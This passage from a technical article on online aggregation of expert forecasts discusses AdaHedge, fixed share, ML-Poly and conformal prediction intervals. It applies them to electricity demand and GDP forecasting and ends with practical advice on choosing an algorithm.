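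Devaine and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that older methods for adapting the rate, including those of Auer and colleagues and of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, also performed poorly on these data. They did not test AdaHedge, which doesn't need to know the range of the losses in advance and so would avoid at least the problem of the million. The GDP study doesn't compare AdaHedge with a rate chosen on past data, so the two approaches that work best in these studies have not been compared on the same data. On historical stock and electricity-price data, as the previous section showed, AdaHedge performed about as well as other self-tuning rules and sometimes worse.

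### When the best expert changes

A learner can have low regret against the best fixed expert and still miss most of the possible gain. In the Slovakian data, the best single expert had an error of 30.4, while a forecaster who knew when to switch experts, up to 50 times in three years, would have had an error of 23.1. In the French data the figures were 0.782 and 0.534. An algorithm such as AdaHedge, whose weights depend on total losses, follows a newly improved expert only after that expert has made up its whole deficit in total loss.

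Fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, shortens the wait. After each round, it takes a small fraction of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all of them, so no expert's weight can fall so low that recovery takes very long. Its performance depends on two parameters that need tuning, the learning rate and the fraction shared. With the best parameters in hindsight, it reduced the error by about 4% on the Slovakian data and 5% on the French data compared with the gradient version of Hedge.

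Switching between experts does not help if they all err in the same direction. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast, so when the COVID lockdown cut French electricity demand within days, models trained on earlier years were all liable to forecast too much. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) adds experts that correct the others. Each new expert is a regression of actual demand on the forecasts of seven base models, with a constant term that can absorb a sudden drop. Fifteen of these experts give older days less weight, with memories ranging from 20 to 5,000 days, and one weights all days equally.

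A short memory adapts quickly but gives noisy estimates. The error bound contains dT/h + hP, up to constants, where d is the number of coefficients, h is the memory length, and P measures how far the best coefficients move over the T days. The best h is sqrt(dT/P), which nobody knows in advance, so the learner runs every memory length in the grid and uses their losses to choose among them.

ML-Poly, which gives each expert its own learning rate and does not use exponentials, combines all 23 forecasts. On 746 days from January 2019 to January 2021, its root mean squared error was 34.7% lower than when it combined only the seven base models. Both versions use the same weighting rule, so the whole gain comes from the added experts. The test covers a single shock and uses actual temperatures, whereas a real forecaster would have had to use predicted ones.

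*Leveraging Graph Neural Networks to Forecast Electricity Consumption* (2024) also uses ML-Poly, to combine neural networks with other models. These studies no longer search a grid of learning rates for the weighting rule, but some tuning is still needed within the experts. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), one added expert had been learning too fast. Slowing its learning improved its forecasts and restored the combination's protection against doing worse than the original model.

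### Prediction intervals, late outcomes and unbounded losses

AdaHedge is also used in conformal prediction, which turns point forecasts into intervals. The simplest version makes the interval wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of the forecaster's past errors. When the data drift, an online version widens the intervals a little after every miss and narrows them slightly after every hit.

Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, give more weight to past errors made under conditions similar to today's. A bandwidth sets how similar the conditions must be, and its best value is unknown, so the method runs five versions with different bandwidths as experts, and AdaHedge sets the probability of using each one. If the loss were only the interval's width, AdaHedge would favour intervals that are too narrow. In rounds where the weighted experts miss too often, the method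 therefore adds a penalty to the loss of each expert that missed, and this penalty grows exponentially with the excess misses so far. Its eventual size isn't known in advance, so it is convenient that AdaHedge doesn't need to know the range of the losses. Lai and Raskutti note that other adaptive rules with a similar bound would also work.

They tested the method on electricity transfers between two Australian states, weekly flu rates in the United States and the volatility of five exchange-traded funds. Its intervals covered 89.9%, 90.0% and 90.0% of the outcomes, against a target of 90%. They were 9%, 17% and 5% narrower than those of the standard online method, which ignores similarity. Very little of this gain is due to AdaHedge, which mainly removes the risk of choosing a bad bandwidth. On the electricity data, a version that used a rule of thumb to set a single bandwidth had intervals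 only 0.8% wider, and in a simulation with uneven noise the difference was 0.2%.

The theoretical guarantee for coverage is also too weak to explain the results. With five experts and widths of at most 1, its bound on excess misses over 10,000 rounds is about 13,700, which is more than could occur. The accurate coverage probably comes from the experts, which each adjust after every hit or miss.

*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) uses AdaHedge for problems where outcomes arrive late. It runs several copies of the algorithm, each with its own total losses, so that each copy receives the outcome of one decision before making its next. If every outcome is four rounds late, five copies are enough. Each copy plays a fifth of the rounds, so the main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of sqrt(5), or about 2.2.

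A forecast can also be a probability distribution, scored by log loss. Log loss has no upper limit, which weakens AdaHedge's bound. *Stochastic online convex optimization. Application to probabilistic time series forecasting* (Wintenberger, 2024) lessens this problem with a scale-free version of Bernstein online aggregation, an exponential-weights method with a second-order correction and several learning rates. The paper combines it with a Newton-type method that updates the mean and variance of a Gaussian forecast as data arrive.

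Earlier bounds were of order ln ln T + E, where E is the largest deviation among the experts, and the new one is of order (ln ln T)^2 + ln E. For roughly Gaussian data, E grows like sqrt(ln T). After 10,000 rounds the two expressions are about 5.3 and 6.0, ignoring constants, so the improvement matters only for very long games or larger deviations. Wintenberger's numerical examples include quantiles of electricity demand and volatility during the COVID crisis.

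### Choosing an algorithm

- Compute the simple average first. In simulations by Ballarin and colleagues where each model saw five of thirty useful predictors, it slightly beat AdaHedge, because every model missed something different.
- If there are no past data to tune on, or the scale of the losses is unclear, use AdaHedge. FTL may do better when the experts are variants of one model, but it has no protection against a bad run.
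- If there are past data, run Hedge over a wide grid of rates and keep the one that has done best. The grid should reach far above the theoretical rate. With the gradient trick, the best rate for the Slovakian data was 5,000 times the theoretical one.
- If the forecasts are numbers that can be averaged, use the gradient trick. AdaHedge accepts such losses as they are.
- If some experts are silent part of the time, use a method with one rate per expert, such as ML-Poly or Adapt-ML-Prod.
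- If the best expert changes, use fixed share, or add copies of the experts with different memory lengths. If all the experts can be wrong in the same direction, add experts that correct the others, because no choice of weights will remove an error they share.
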